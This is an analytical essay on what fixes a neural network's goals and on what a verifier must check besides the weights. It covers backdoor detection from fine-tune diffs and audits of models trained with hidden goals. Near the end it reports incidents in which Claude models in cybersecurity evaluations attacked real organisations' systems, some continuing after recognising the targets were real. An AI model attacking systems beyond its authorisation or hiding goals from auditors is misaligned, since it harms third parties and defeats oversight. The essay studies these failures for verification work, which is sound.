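Methods for reading a network's internals take labels from outside the network. Less obviously, they also take their inputs from outside, and the choice of inputs can greatly affect what a unit seems to represent. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from different sources through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, keeping its weights the same. They then looked at the sentences that most strongly activated unit 221 in its last layer. When the sentences came from a question-and-answer website, the top ones asked about the meaning of particular songs. When they came from a Wikipedia dataset, the top ones were about events on particular dates, and when they came from novels, the top ones were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

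The full study used 624,712 sentences from four collections. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the sentences that most strongly activated one unit, the sentences that scored highest along a random direction in the activations, or sentences picked at random, and the annotators didn't know which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for units, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the random sets. So the patterns were real, but random directions produced them about as often as units did. Each unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

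Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed most of this to geometry. Sentences from each collection occupy their own region of activation space, where similar sentences are close together. The sentences farthest in any direction within a region are therefore similar to each other, but they differ from those farthest in that direction in another region. They also found some words whose frequency rose or fell steadily along a unit's direction, but often in only one collection. In the novels, 27% of the unit-word pairs they tested had such a trend, but only 7.4% had one in both the novels and the Wikipedia dataset.

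An internalist can regard this as a sampling error, because the weights do determine how strongly unit 221 responds to every possible sentence, and a larger sample would give a fairer picture. But nobody can run every possible sentence, and if every string of words were equally common in the sample, almost all of it would be gibberish. Anyone who describes what the unit responds to therefore has to decide which sentences matter, and a sentence usually counts because people write sentences like it.

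Sparse autoencoders, which became popular after the BERT study, are meant to find clearer units than the network's own. Each is a second network trained to reproduce the first network's activations through a much wider middle layer in which nearly every value must be zero. The largest one Anthropic built for its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 had 34 million units, about 100 of which were active at a time. One unit responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Chalmers notes that other bridges activate it too. He is also uneasy that a Claude model judged what each input was about, which makes one network's interpretation of the world the standard for interpreting another.

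The features that a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on the random numbers its training starts from, not only on the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only those starting numbers. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 units and were trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were the same in different runs. They conclude that researchers should treat the features as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model truly uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) likewise calls such features underdetermined.

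*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder can reproduce the activations well after much less data than researchers usually use, but that the particular features it learns become repeatable only with more data. Someone who checked only how well the activations were reproduced would not notice that the features might have been different. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) aims to remove the dependence on outside text by training on text that the model itself generates. This should appeal to internalists because the sample then comes from the weights. However, a model in use also has to respond to what its users write, which may not resemble anything it would write on its own.

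Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and Williams and colleagues think the choice of parts in a network should similarly depend on whether someone wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. Some divisions are still better than others, since an intervention on a badly chosen part won't have the predicted effect.

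### A probe for goals

Most of these methods look for something like a concept or a belief. Chalmers says it isn't obvious how to extend probes to goals, because nobody has independent information about a network's goals to make the labels from. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, attempt something related, a classifier that estimates how goal-directed a policy is without identifying its goal.

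They compare two ways of producing a policy. One picks actions at random, and the other picks a random reward function and then finds a policy that does well by it. The goal-directedness of a policy $\pi$ is the ratio of its probability under the second procedure to its probability under the first. That ratio is hard to calculate, but if policies of both kinds are equally common, a classifier that gives probability $c$ that $\pi$ came from a reward function also gives the ratio:

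$$G(\pi) = \frac{c}{1-c}.$$

A policy that the classifier rates 80% likely to have come from a reward function scores 4, and one it rates 50% likely scores 1.

Xu and Rivera tested this on 10,000 small random environments with ten states and four actions. In half of them they calculated the best policy for a randomly chosen reward, and in the other half they used a random policy. The most useful clue was whether the policy ever chose an action that left the agent where it was, which goal-directed policies tended to avoid. The next most useful was how many other states the agent could reach from the ones it visited. Neither clue is in the policy, which is only a list of entries such as "in state 7, take action 3". The classifier needs the environment's dynamics to determine whether action 3 leaves the agent in state 7, so the same list could score high in one environment and low in another.

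Xu and Rivera then turned to a real network, Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained copies of it further on school mathematics problems, correcting some copies on every token of the answer and others on only one random token, which they treat as similar to a reward that arrives rarely. They then trained a classifier to use the copies' activations to tell the two kinds apart. On copies trained on a different set of mathematics problems, the classifier gave its highest scores to those corrected on one token, lower scores to those corrected on ten, and the lowest to those corrected on all of them.

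The classifier found a trace of training in the activations, and that trace carried over to new data. To call it goal-directedness, one also has to accept that rarer corrections make a model more goal-directed, and the evidence for that is thin. Xu and Rivera describe their results as preliminary. The labels again came from the engineers' record of what they had done to each copy.

MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply their measure to hidden states by searching for a score that depends on a network's internal activations and predicts its behaviour. This would use more of the internals than any of the methods above. If the search succeeded, it might show that a network acts to keep a certain activation high, and somebody would then have to work out what that activation stood for.

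### Reading weights without data

Other researchers have tried to do without datasets. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes the purest version of the task, in which a language model receives another network's weights as text and cannot run the network. This is more like reading a program than observing a computation. A reader who did it perfectly would know which numbers the network produces from any input numbers, but would still need the table to learn that 17 is "left".

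*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents WeightLens, a method that interprets features from the weights, without a dataset or a second model to write the explanations. It matches or outperforms earlier methods on context-independent features, which respond to a token regardless of the surrounding text. This restriction is understandable, because describing a context-dependent feature requires knowing which contexts occur. The features come from transcoders, more readable substitutes for parts of the model, which researchers train on activations from ordinary text, so WeightLens still depends indirectly on data.

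*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) does something similar for CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. It uses standard algebra to break the weights into independent directions, then attaches concepts to them without using images. The concepts are named in a human language, so someone still has to provide a vocabulary. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks at single weights in models whose training forced most weights to zero. An explanation has to account for a nonzero weight's effect without being so broad that it would fit anything. The paper measures that effect by how much worse the model's predictions get without the weight, which requires text for the model to predict.

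The clearest results come from work on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Engineers often suspect that a backdoor entered during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. They can then subtract the old weights from the new ones and study the difference. *Watch the Weights* (2025) extracts the main directions of this difference and uses them to flag suspicious prompts. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the method catches between 56% and 100% of the prompts with a trigger, with false alarms on at most 1% of the others. However, it needs a sample of prompts for calibration and can detect only behaviours that appear in that sample.

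Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translate the difference in weights into words. They use the original model to rank vocabulary tokens by how strongly the difference points to them. In 11 of 12 settings, a token that named the backdoor was among the first ten. If a system runs with the swapped token table, an inspector who used the ordinary one would get the same ranking of token numbers but name the wrong trigger.

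Their method also stops detecting the backdoor if somebody renumbers the altered model's hidden units and moves each unit's weights along with it. The model still computes exactly what it did before, but subtracting the old weights now compares unrelated units. The method works only when the two models still share a numbering, which they normally do because one descends from the other, so it relies on a fact about the models' history. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that methods which compare activations or outputs survive the renumbering but break easily when fine-tuning penalises the model for giving the backdoor's words any probability on ordinary inputs.

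If no earlier version is available, other networks can serve for comparison. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, supported detectors that learn from collections of networks already labelled clean or poisoned. One detector treats all of a network's weights as a single long list and looks for a rule that separates clean networks from poisoned ones. It needs no inputs for the network it inspects, but its result depends on the labels of the other networks.

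### Audits of models with planted goals

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a test of whether people could find a hidden goal in a language model. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One invented bias was to score recipes higher if they included chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases. It also catered to others that its training had never rewarded, so it seemed to have acquired the general aim of satisfying reward models' biases.

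Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

The result is good evidence that more access helps, but it doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, since the three successful teams had both. An externalist has a further reason to care about the data. A team with only the weights might have discovered that the model treats reward models as liking chocolate, but it couldn't have learned from the weights that this was fiction, because honest documents with the same wording would have had the same effect on them.

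*AuditBench* (2026) makes this kind of test repeatable. It provides 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to some country, and not to confess it when asked. An automated investigator tried to find the behaviours with various sets of tools. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with black-box tools, which work only with prompts and answers. The most effective of these used other models to generate varied prompts. Models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations, and stronger training against confession made auditing harder.

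This looks like the opposite of what happened to Anthropic's fourth team, but the tasks differ. A planted flattery habit shows in answers once someone asks the right question, whereas investigators had to trace the chocolate and the other oddities of the 2025 model to a common aim. The success of varied prompts also fits the CoinRun experiments, where a few unfamiliar levels exposed a goal that thousands of ordinary ones had not. Each prompt slightly changes the model's surroundings, and the variety came from the other models that wrote the prompts.

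### Cracks, shadows and Egan's gloss

Philosophers had a dispute in the 1980s and 1990s about whether a theory of an internal calculation also has to mention the outside world. It concerned David Marr's theory of vision, which describes early vision as a series of calculations on the pattern of light that reaches the eye. One step looks for places where the brightness changes suddenly. A simplified version takes each point's two neighbours, adds their brightness and subtracts twice its own. For a row of points with brightness

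$$10,\ 10,\ 2,\ 2,\ 10,\ 10$$

the four inner points give $-8, 8, 8, -8$. The sign changes twice, once at each edge of the dark strip.

The strip could be a crack in a rock or a thin shadow. Burge used the example of a world of shadows and a world of cracks to comment on Marr's theory of vision, which he thought should assign different contents in the two worlds. Gabriel Segal replied that nothing in the calculation distinguishes cracks from shadows, so the theory should assign the visual state one broader content, covering both, in both worlds. On Burge's reading, a viewer from the shadow world who sees a stray crack makes a mistake, while on Segal's, a viewer from either world is right whether a crack or a shadow is there.

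Frances Egan rejected their shared assumption that the theory of the calculation assigns contents like "shadow" or "crack". In her view, the theory specifies the mathematical function that the visual system computes. The system would compute this function in any surroundings, so its computational content is internal, though computing it would help an animal see only in some surroundings. Contents such as "edge" or "shadow" belong to what she calls a gloss, an informal commentary that theorists add to connect the mathematics with the ability they set out to explain. Which gloss is right depends on the animal's normal surroundings and on what the theorist wants to know.

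Applied to a language model, this sensibly assigns the function from token numbers to token numbers to the network, and the words "left" and "right" to the gloss. Deployment functions would then be one principled way of choosing a gloss. On this view, the datasets and labels behind probes do not contaminate the result, because the gloss has to come from outside the network.

Even the mathematics needs interpreting. A weight on a disk is a string of bits, and the sixteen bits 0011110000000000 stand for 1 in one common format and for 1/128 in another. But the machine that runs the network adds and multiplies the bits according to one of these formats, and a reader could find out which by examining the machine. Nothing inside the system settles the choice between cracks and shadows in this way.

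Egan's view is harder to accept for goals than for vision. If "the tank is full of water" is part of the gloss, the network itself has only a mathematical function and no particular aim, so whether it succeeded depends partly on an interpreter's purposes. Burge could reply that explaining some facts requires describing things in the world, whatever anyone's purposes are. If animals in the crack world regularly avoid breaking their legs, the explanation has to mention that the things they see and step over are cracks.

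### Does the inside need the outside?

Cappelen and Dever go further than Egan and deny that the tools discussed here detect mental states at all. They argue that a positive result from such tools is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a mental state.

One argument against sufficiency concerns a unit in an image classifier. A researcher generates the picture that activates the unit most, sees a dog's snout in it, and concludes that the network recognises dogs partly by detecting snouts. But the picture is only an arrangement of pixels that the researcher interprets as a snout, so some further fact has to make the unit's state about snouts. Similarly, if a pattern of neurons shaped like Argentina lit up whenever somebody thought of Aristotle, that would be strange, but it wouldn't mean that the person was thinking of Argentina.

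They allow that there may be some such further fact, for example that snouts reliably cause the state. Researchers rely on this kind of fact when they run labelled photographs through the network, so the objection applies mainly to those who overlook that reliance. The objection is also weaker when an intervention supports the label. If suppressing the unit makes the network miss dogs whose snouts are visible but has no effect on dogs seen from behind, it is reasonable to call the unit a snout detector, provided the pictures are of dogs.

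Cappelen and Dever's argument against necessity concerns rules. They imagine a speaker who produces sentences by shortcuts, mostly by adapting remembered ones, while a separate part of the brain that contains the rules of grammar occasionally checks and corrects the results. They say this speaker follows the rules, although someone who watched the brain during ordinary speech would see only shortcuts. The checker could equally be outside the head, such as a linguist or a whole community. A language model resembles a speaker corrected by a community, since its habits came from fitting text by people who follow the rules. If this is right, a search of its internals could miss a rule that it follows. An internalist would say that the model merely conforms to the rule, and the example doesn't refute this.

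Friedman and Duede complain that researchers look at internals without enough attention to behaviour in varied conditions. They illustrate this with the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. For the length of a trial, a defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance guides what she says in court, so there it looks like belief. But acceptance varies with what is at stake and does not simply follow the evidence. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones would not reveal whether a model believes something or only accepts it. To find out, a researcher would have to vary the stakes and the evidence and see what changed.

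Friedman and Duede make a similar point about aims. Earlier work found that when Claude writes a couplet, it picks a rhyme word in advance, but a word it didn't pick still influences the line. One philosopher took this as evidence against calling the internal state an intention, because someone who intends to do one thing normally stops considering the alternatives. Friedman and Duede reply that people often choose a plan that leaves a second plan open. The unchosen word's influence could reflect a lack of commitment or a sensible precaution, and it is hard to tell which without seeing how the model behaves when its first choice stops working.

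Their best case comes from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find their way in the dark with an electric field, and they adjust the field when another fish's signal interferes with it. Researchers had studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They had to watch fish catching prey to realise that signals over the whole body mostly come from other fish, while prey produce small local ones. When they applied local signals, they found a filtering mechanism in the brain that the earlier experiments had missed.

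Friedman and Duede think a language model's surroundings are a conversation. They propose varying the training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools the model can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. Chalmers's thought log already allows an interpreter to use facts about the environment, so the two proposals are more alike than Friedman and Duede's criticism suggests.

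An internalist can accept most of what they say, since all the behaviour they want to study still follows from the internals and the inputs. But the fish had to be fed before anyone knew which inputs to choose. Similarly, a researcher can test a copy of the email assistant with thousands of prompts and tools, but to know which resemble its actual work, she has to find out who writes to it and where its emails go.

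## What must a verifier specify besides the weights?

A verifier is a person or body that checks whether a trained system has acceptable goals, such as a regulator, an outside auditor or the developer's own safety team. Finding out who writes to the email assistant and where its emails go is part of a verifier's job. A verifier needs a set of facts to work from, as Lewis's interpreter did when he started from the physical facts about Karl. The weights belong in that set on any theory of content, but the theories disagree about what else does.

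| Theory of content | Weights | Training record | Deployment environment | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: internals alone fix content | Yes | No | No | No |
| Historical: selection or training fixes it | Yes | Yes | For goals that come from instructions | No |
| Present-environment: current causes and effects fix it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Use-based: people's purposes fix it | Yes | No | Yes, to see what serves the purpose | Yes |

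Even if the narrow theory is true, a verifier needs facts about the deployment environment to judge whether a goal is acceptable. Suppose the email assistant's whole goal is "the person on this thread replies". The verifier can identify this goal from the internals alone, but whether it is acceptable depends on who the person is. It is fine to press a supplier for an overdue answer, but not to press a witness in a trial.

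On a historical theory, a verifier needs the training record, because different histories can end in the same weights. The record could in principle replace the weights, since a verifier with the starting weights, the data in order and the training program could rerun the training and get the same network, provided her hardware rounded numbers in the same way. In the 2025 audit of a model with a planted goal, the three teams that found the goal had both the weights and the training data.

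The present-environment and use-based theories disagree about whether a network can be systematically wrong. If present wiring fixes content, the L/R network wants whatever it mostly brings about in environment B. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* contrasts deployment functions with role functions, which are the causal contributions that parts make to a larger system. If a part with only a role function starts behaving differently, its role has changed, but it hasn't malfunctioned. People's purposes supply a standard for malfunction, so a verifier must specify what the system is for before calling something a failure.

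### Guarantees relative to a world model

One family of proposals makes the environment an explicit part of the check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme with three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. What this paper calls the verifier is a procedure that produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does.

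The L/R network is small enough to try this on. Let the specification be that the network reaches L at least 70% of the time. With environment A as the world model, the proof takes one line, since the network presses button 1 with probability 0.731 and button 1 always leads to L. In environment C, where a quarter of actions misfire, the probability is

$$0.731 \times 0.75 + 0.269 \times 0.25 = 0.616,$$

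and the network fails. In B it is 0.269.

Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a guarantee to rest on a set of world models or a probability distribution over them. If a verifier gives A a probability of 95% and B the other 5%, the network reaches L with probability 0.708 and passes. If she gives B 10%, the probability of reaching L falls to 0.685 and the network fails, although its weights are the same.

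In this proposal, the world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where feasible it should err on the side of including too much. The specification also comes from outside the network. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society settle it by collective deliberation, and they concede that terms such as "harm" and "cause" are hard to formalise.

Some later work would have the agent supply the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a model of their surroundings as they act, along with a more abstract, symbolic version that a program can prove things about. Such an agent could move to a new environment without anyone writing a new model for it. But if the proof relies on the agent's own model and that model is wrong, the agent may pass a check that it ought to fail.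 Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that accurate prediction is not enough to show that a world model is safe. Errors can enter through observations, memory or the feedback that updates the model, and updates can make them last. Somebody still has to compare the model with the world, even if the agent wrote it.

### Proofs for a stated distribution of inputs

A verifier might prefer a result about the network alone. The weights determine an output, or the probabilities of several outputs, for every input, so in principle she could prove how often the outputs are acceptable without any model of what happens next. But "how often" depends on which inputs occur. If $D$ is a probability distribution over inputs and $\eta$ is the permitted failure rate, the theorem has the form

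$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\text{the output for } x \text{ is unacceptable}] \le \eta.$$

Suppose the inputs in use follow another distribution, $D'$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that $D$ and $D'$ give to any set of inputs. The failure rate in use is then at most $\eta + \varepsilon$. This is reassuring for common, minor failures. If $\eta$ is 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the bound rises only to 0.011. For rare disasters, the same $\varepsilon$ makes the guarantee useless, because it raises a bound of one in a million to about one in a thousand.

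A proof that the CoinRun network nearly always gets the coin on levels from its training generator could be correct and still not show what the network does when the coin is in a different place, because the generator never produced such levels.

Tests also rely on assumptions about the environment. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a human having to intervene, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles in the same operating domain. This is weak evidence even within that domain, since a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still complete a given million without failure 37% of the time. Self-driving cars may also change the operating domain, if human drivers become more aggressive around them once they are used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented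 situations in the same way.

Knowing how a system works inside can give a stronger bound, but again only when combined with outside facts. Suppose a car has a camera and a laser scanner, each of which misses one obstacle in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both will miss the same obstacle only once in a million. Thick fog could blind both, so whether the failures are independent depends on the weather as well as the car.

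### Safety cases and their contexts

In other safety-critical industries, developers combine such evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Because the context is part of the claim, a developer who changes it needs a new argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes degrees of deployment, from access through the developer's own interface to publication of the weights. A developer who publishes the weights can say very little about the context, because anyone can then connect the network to anything.

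In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. The context of such a case is therefore the training environment. That suits dangers that arise during training, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, but it doesn't settle what the finished model will pursue once people use it.

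Following the guidelines would, however, produce much of what a historical theory requires. OpenAI wants developers to clean up training data, avoid rewarding models that exploit flaws in their tasks, and store transcripts where nobody can alter them. Developers should also be able to trace where a misaligned model's outputs went, such as into another model's training data, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A later model might get some of its habits from those outputs.

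Outside assessors now have some access to such records. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Depending on what they are assessing, they receive saved versions of the models, source code, training and evaluation data, and documentation. thezvi complains that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo will examine whether models might covertly work against their developers. It needs the training record to check that training gave the models no incentive to do so, and it needs to know what they did in deployment to check that they have not tried it during internal use. The other two claims it will assess are that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour and that monitors could detect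 the reasoning behind it.

### What the models took their targets to be

Several evaluations went wrong in 2026 because the environment differed from what their designers had specified. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes tests in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden information. Each model's prompt presented the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that ran the evaluations. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. These six runs involved three organisations and three models.

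Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company whose name matched a real company's web domain. When it had trouble reaching the fictional company, it came across the real one and assumed this was the intended target. In all four runs, its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real, but it didn't stop in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

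Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack, and wrong, if the internet was real. It then decided that it was still in a simulation, because it did not recognise the authorities vouching for its secure connections and because the systems gave the date as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. Its actions affected 15 real systems. It mistook the automated scanners on some of them for scripted actors, and one system belonged to a security company that it had not known existed.

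An internal research model also treated real machines as part of the exercise. Later in its run, it noticed that the machine it had got into was unrelated to the challenge, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 received the same false assurance. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

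Anthropic says it found no evidence in the first three incidents that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, and that the failure was closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic was assessing its own models, and was arranging for METR to review the transcripts independently. Anthropic also thinks the lengths Mythos 5 went to were not ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

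### Is a simulated goal the same as a live one?

Theories of content differ on what Opus 4.7 wanted. On a historical theory, the company's name in the task refers to the company the scenario's author had in mind, so the model wanted to get into the fictional company but broke into a real one with the same name. On a present-environment theory, its target was the company it actually reached. On a narrow theory, it wanted to get into "the company of this name that I can reach", which could be either. On a use-based theory, the exercise was meant to measure the model's skill, and breaking into a real company served nobody's purpose.

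The historical account seems best here, because the flag was in the simulated network and the model could not have completed its task anywhere else. But a verifier will care more about whether the model would still have gone after the flag if it had been sure its target was real. If a model in a sealed simulation believes nothing there is real, "get the flag" and "get the flag without attacking anyone real" lead to the same actions, as going to the coin and going to the wall did in CoinRun training.

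Suppose that a model gives the flag a value of 1, counts an attack on a real organisation as a loss of $c$, and estimates the probability that its target is real as $\rho$. It goes ahead if

$$\rho c < 1.$$

A model with $c = 20$ goes ahead when $\rho$ is 0.01 and stops when $\rho$ is 0.9, while a model with $c = 0$ always goes ahead. The two behave identically in any test that keeps $\rho$ below 0.05, no matter how many times the verifier repeats the test.

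As with the L/R network, behaviour depends on the product of a belief and a desire. To estimate $c$, a verifier needs to know what the model believes about its situation, which the transcripts help to show. The research model stopped when it got good evidence that the target was real, so it seems to have had some aversion to attacking real organisations. Opus 4.7's case is less clear. If it thought the company had agreed to take part, it may have had the same aversion but a false belief. Anthropic's report attributes this sort of reasoning to the model in two of the four runs, but later uses it to explain every run in which the model knew the system was real and carried on.

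Mythos 5 briefly had a high $\rho$, then reasoned its way to a low one on poor evidence, when caution would have meant giving up the flag. One run can't show whether this was a habit. If it was, the model's stated scruples would have little effect on its actions, and a verifier should treat it as if $c$ were low.

A model can also behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that tests alone can hardly rule out that a system is detecting features unique to the test environment and acting accordingly. OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to track whether models can tell they are being tested and to set thresholds that block further progress.

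Some goals, such as winning at chess, carry over from a simulation to the real world, but others, such as getting a reply from Anna, may not. A concern for real people is harder to check, because a verifier can observe it only if the model thinks during the test that it might be dealing with real people.

### Choosing what to check

Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. It adds that the safeguards on its publicly available models, which were switched off for these tests, would have blocked the behaviour. The same weights would therefore have done different things with a different prompt or with the safeguards on. Before a verifier can answer whether Opus 4.7 is safe, she has to specify which prompt and safeguards the question assumes.

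Chalmers's distinction between dispositional and occurrent attitudes helps explain why the weights are not enough. People have dispositional attitudes even when asleep, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, while occurrent attitudes are active at a particular moment. Chalmers expects a neural network's dispositional attitudes to be in its weights and its occurrent ones in its activations. The email assistant's goal about Anna is occurrent, so a verifier who examined only the weights would find at most a general readiness to follow instructions.

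| What the verifier checks | What this adds | What makes the check out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Tendencies that every copy shares | Further training |
| Weights and standing instructions | What a particular product pursues before a user writes to it | An edit to the instructions |
| The same, with tools | Which effects are within reach | A new tool, or a change in what a tool connects to |
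| The same, with stored memory | Aims left over from earlier sessions | The next session |
| The whole deployment, including monitors and other agents | What the combination does | Any of these |

Stored memory can give a system an aim that appears in neither its weights nor its instructions. Suppose the email assistant keeps notes, including "Anna is slow, so write to her manager too". In its next session, it may start writing to the manager although nobody has asked it to. A verifier who approved the product before the note was written could not have seen it.

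The more a verifier specifies besides the weights, the more versions of the system there are to check. If an operator can switch each of 20 tools on or off, there are $2^{20}$ possible sets of tools, more than a million, and nobody will test them all. It makes sense to divide the work between a verifier of the weights, who can look for tendencies that would be unacceptable with any instructions or tools, and a verifier of the deployment, who can check what the system will pursue in that setting and repeat the check when something changes.

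*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates models and safeguards and judges whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. During training it relies heavily on containment, because it is less certain of the model's alignment. During deployment it relies more on alignment and on controls built into the system. A model that passes at the research stage has therefore passed as part of a contained system, and needs another review before people outside that system can use it.

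### Can a verifier do without goals?

All this specifying may seem to make goals unnecessary. Once a verifier has chosen a system and described its environment, she can calculate what will happen. For the L/R network, the probability of ending in a given cell is

$$\Pr(\text{cell}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\, P(\text{cell} \mid a),$$

so in environment B it ends in R 73.1% of the time. Anyone who would be harmed by its arrival in R wants to know that number. Whether the network wants R, or wants L and is wrong about its controls, makes no difference to it. Guaranteed safe AI can work the same way, since its specification can list unacceptable effects without mentioning what the system wants.

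This is the strongest objection to verifying goals, and it is correct for a fixed system in a known environment. But people also have to approve systems for environments that nobody has listed, and knowing a system's goal can help them predict what it will do there. Chalmers suggests that even a thermostat has a goal in an extended sense, for example that the temperature should be 70 degrees. Someone who knows this goal can predict what the thermostat will do when a guest opens a window or the owner buys a bigger heater, without having modelled either event in advance. Similarly, the two descriptions of the L/R network in B lead to different predictions if engineers later retrain it to recognise where its buttons lead. If retraining leaves its goal unchanged, a network that wanted L will switch to button 2, and one that wanted R will not.

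Developers sometimes fail to anticipate the environments their models will act in. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that evaluations before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had seen. Anthropic's evaluators had specified an environment without the internet, and a forecast of effects in that environment would have been that no real organisation would come to harm. Someone who had described the models as trying to get the flag by any route they believed was part of the exercise would have been better prepared for what happened.

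The weights already determine what a system does in environments the verifier hasn't listed, so she could run a copy there, but only after someone had thought of those environments. A stronger reason to list them is that attributing the wrong goal to a system is worse than attributing none. For example, "It wants the coin" would have been a bad guide to the CoinRun agent's behaviour. A verifier should therefore trust a goal only as far as it has predicted behaviour in environments that weren't used to choose it.

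The verifier can also approve a system without settling on one goal. If the evidence is consistent with both "get the flag" and "get the flag without attacking anyone real", she can limit approval to uses in which either goal would be acceptable. Further tests can then justify relaxing that limit.

### Every environment in a class

Between a single listed environment and every possible one, there is a middle course, which is to prove a property for a whole class of environments. Suppose a verifier knows that the L/R network's controls sometimes misfire, but not how often. If $m$ is the misfire rate, the probability of reaching L is

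$$0.731(1-m) + 0.269m = 0.731 - 0.462m.$$

For every rate up to 25%, the network reaches L at least 61.6% of the time. Inverse reinforcement learning would attribute to it a preference for L of $1/(1-2m)$, which is positive for any rate $m$ below 50%. So, under the calculation's assumptions about rewards and choices, a verifier who knows only that the rate is at most 25% can say that the network prefers L to R, but not how strongly.

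A larger class gives a weaker guarantee. If the verifier includes every misfire rate up to 100%, at which the controls are swapped, she can guarantee only that the network reaches L at least 26.9% of the time, and she can no longer say which cell it prefers.

No guarantee that a network will avoid a particular outcome can cover every environment, because in some possible environment every action leads to that outcome. A guarantee about outputs can cover every environment. For example, if a network can't produce an email to an address outside an approved list, this is true whatever the email system does with its messages. The protection this gives still depends on the world, because an approved address may pass to a new owner.

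The variables in the world model limit what a verifier can specify and which environments she can distinguish. If the model records which machines are on a network but not who owns them, the specification can't include "never attack a third party", and a simulated company and a real one count as the same environment in the proof. The verifier has to notice that ownership matters before she can prove anything about it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling more than seems necessary, which would reduce the risk of omitting a variable that matters but can't remove it.

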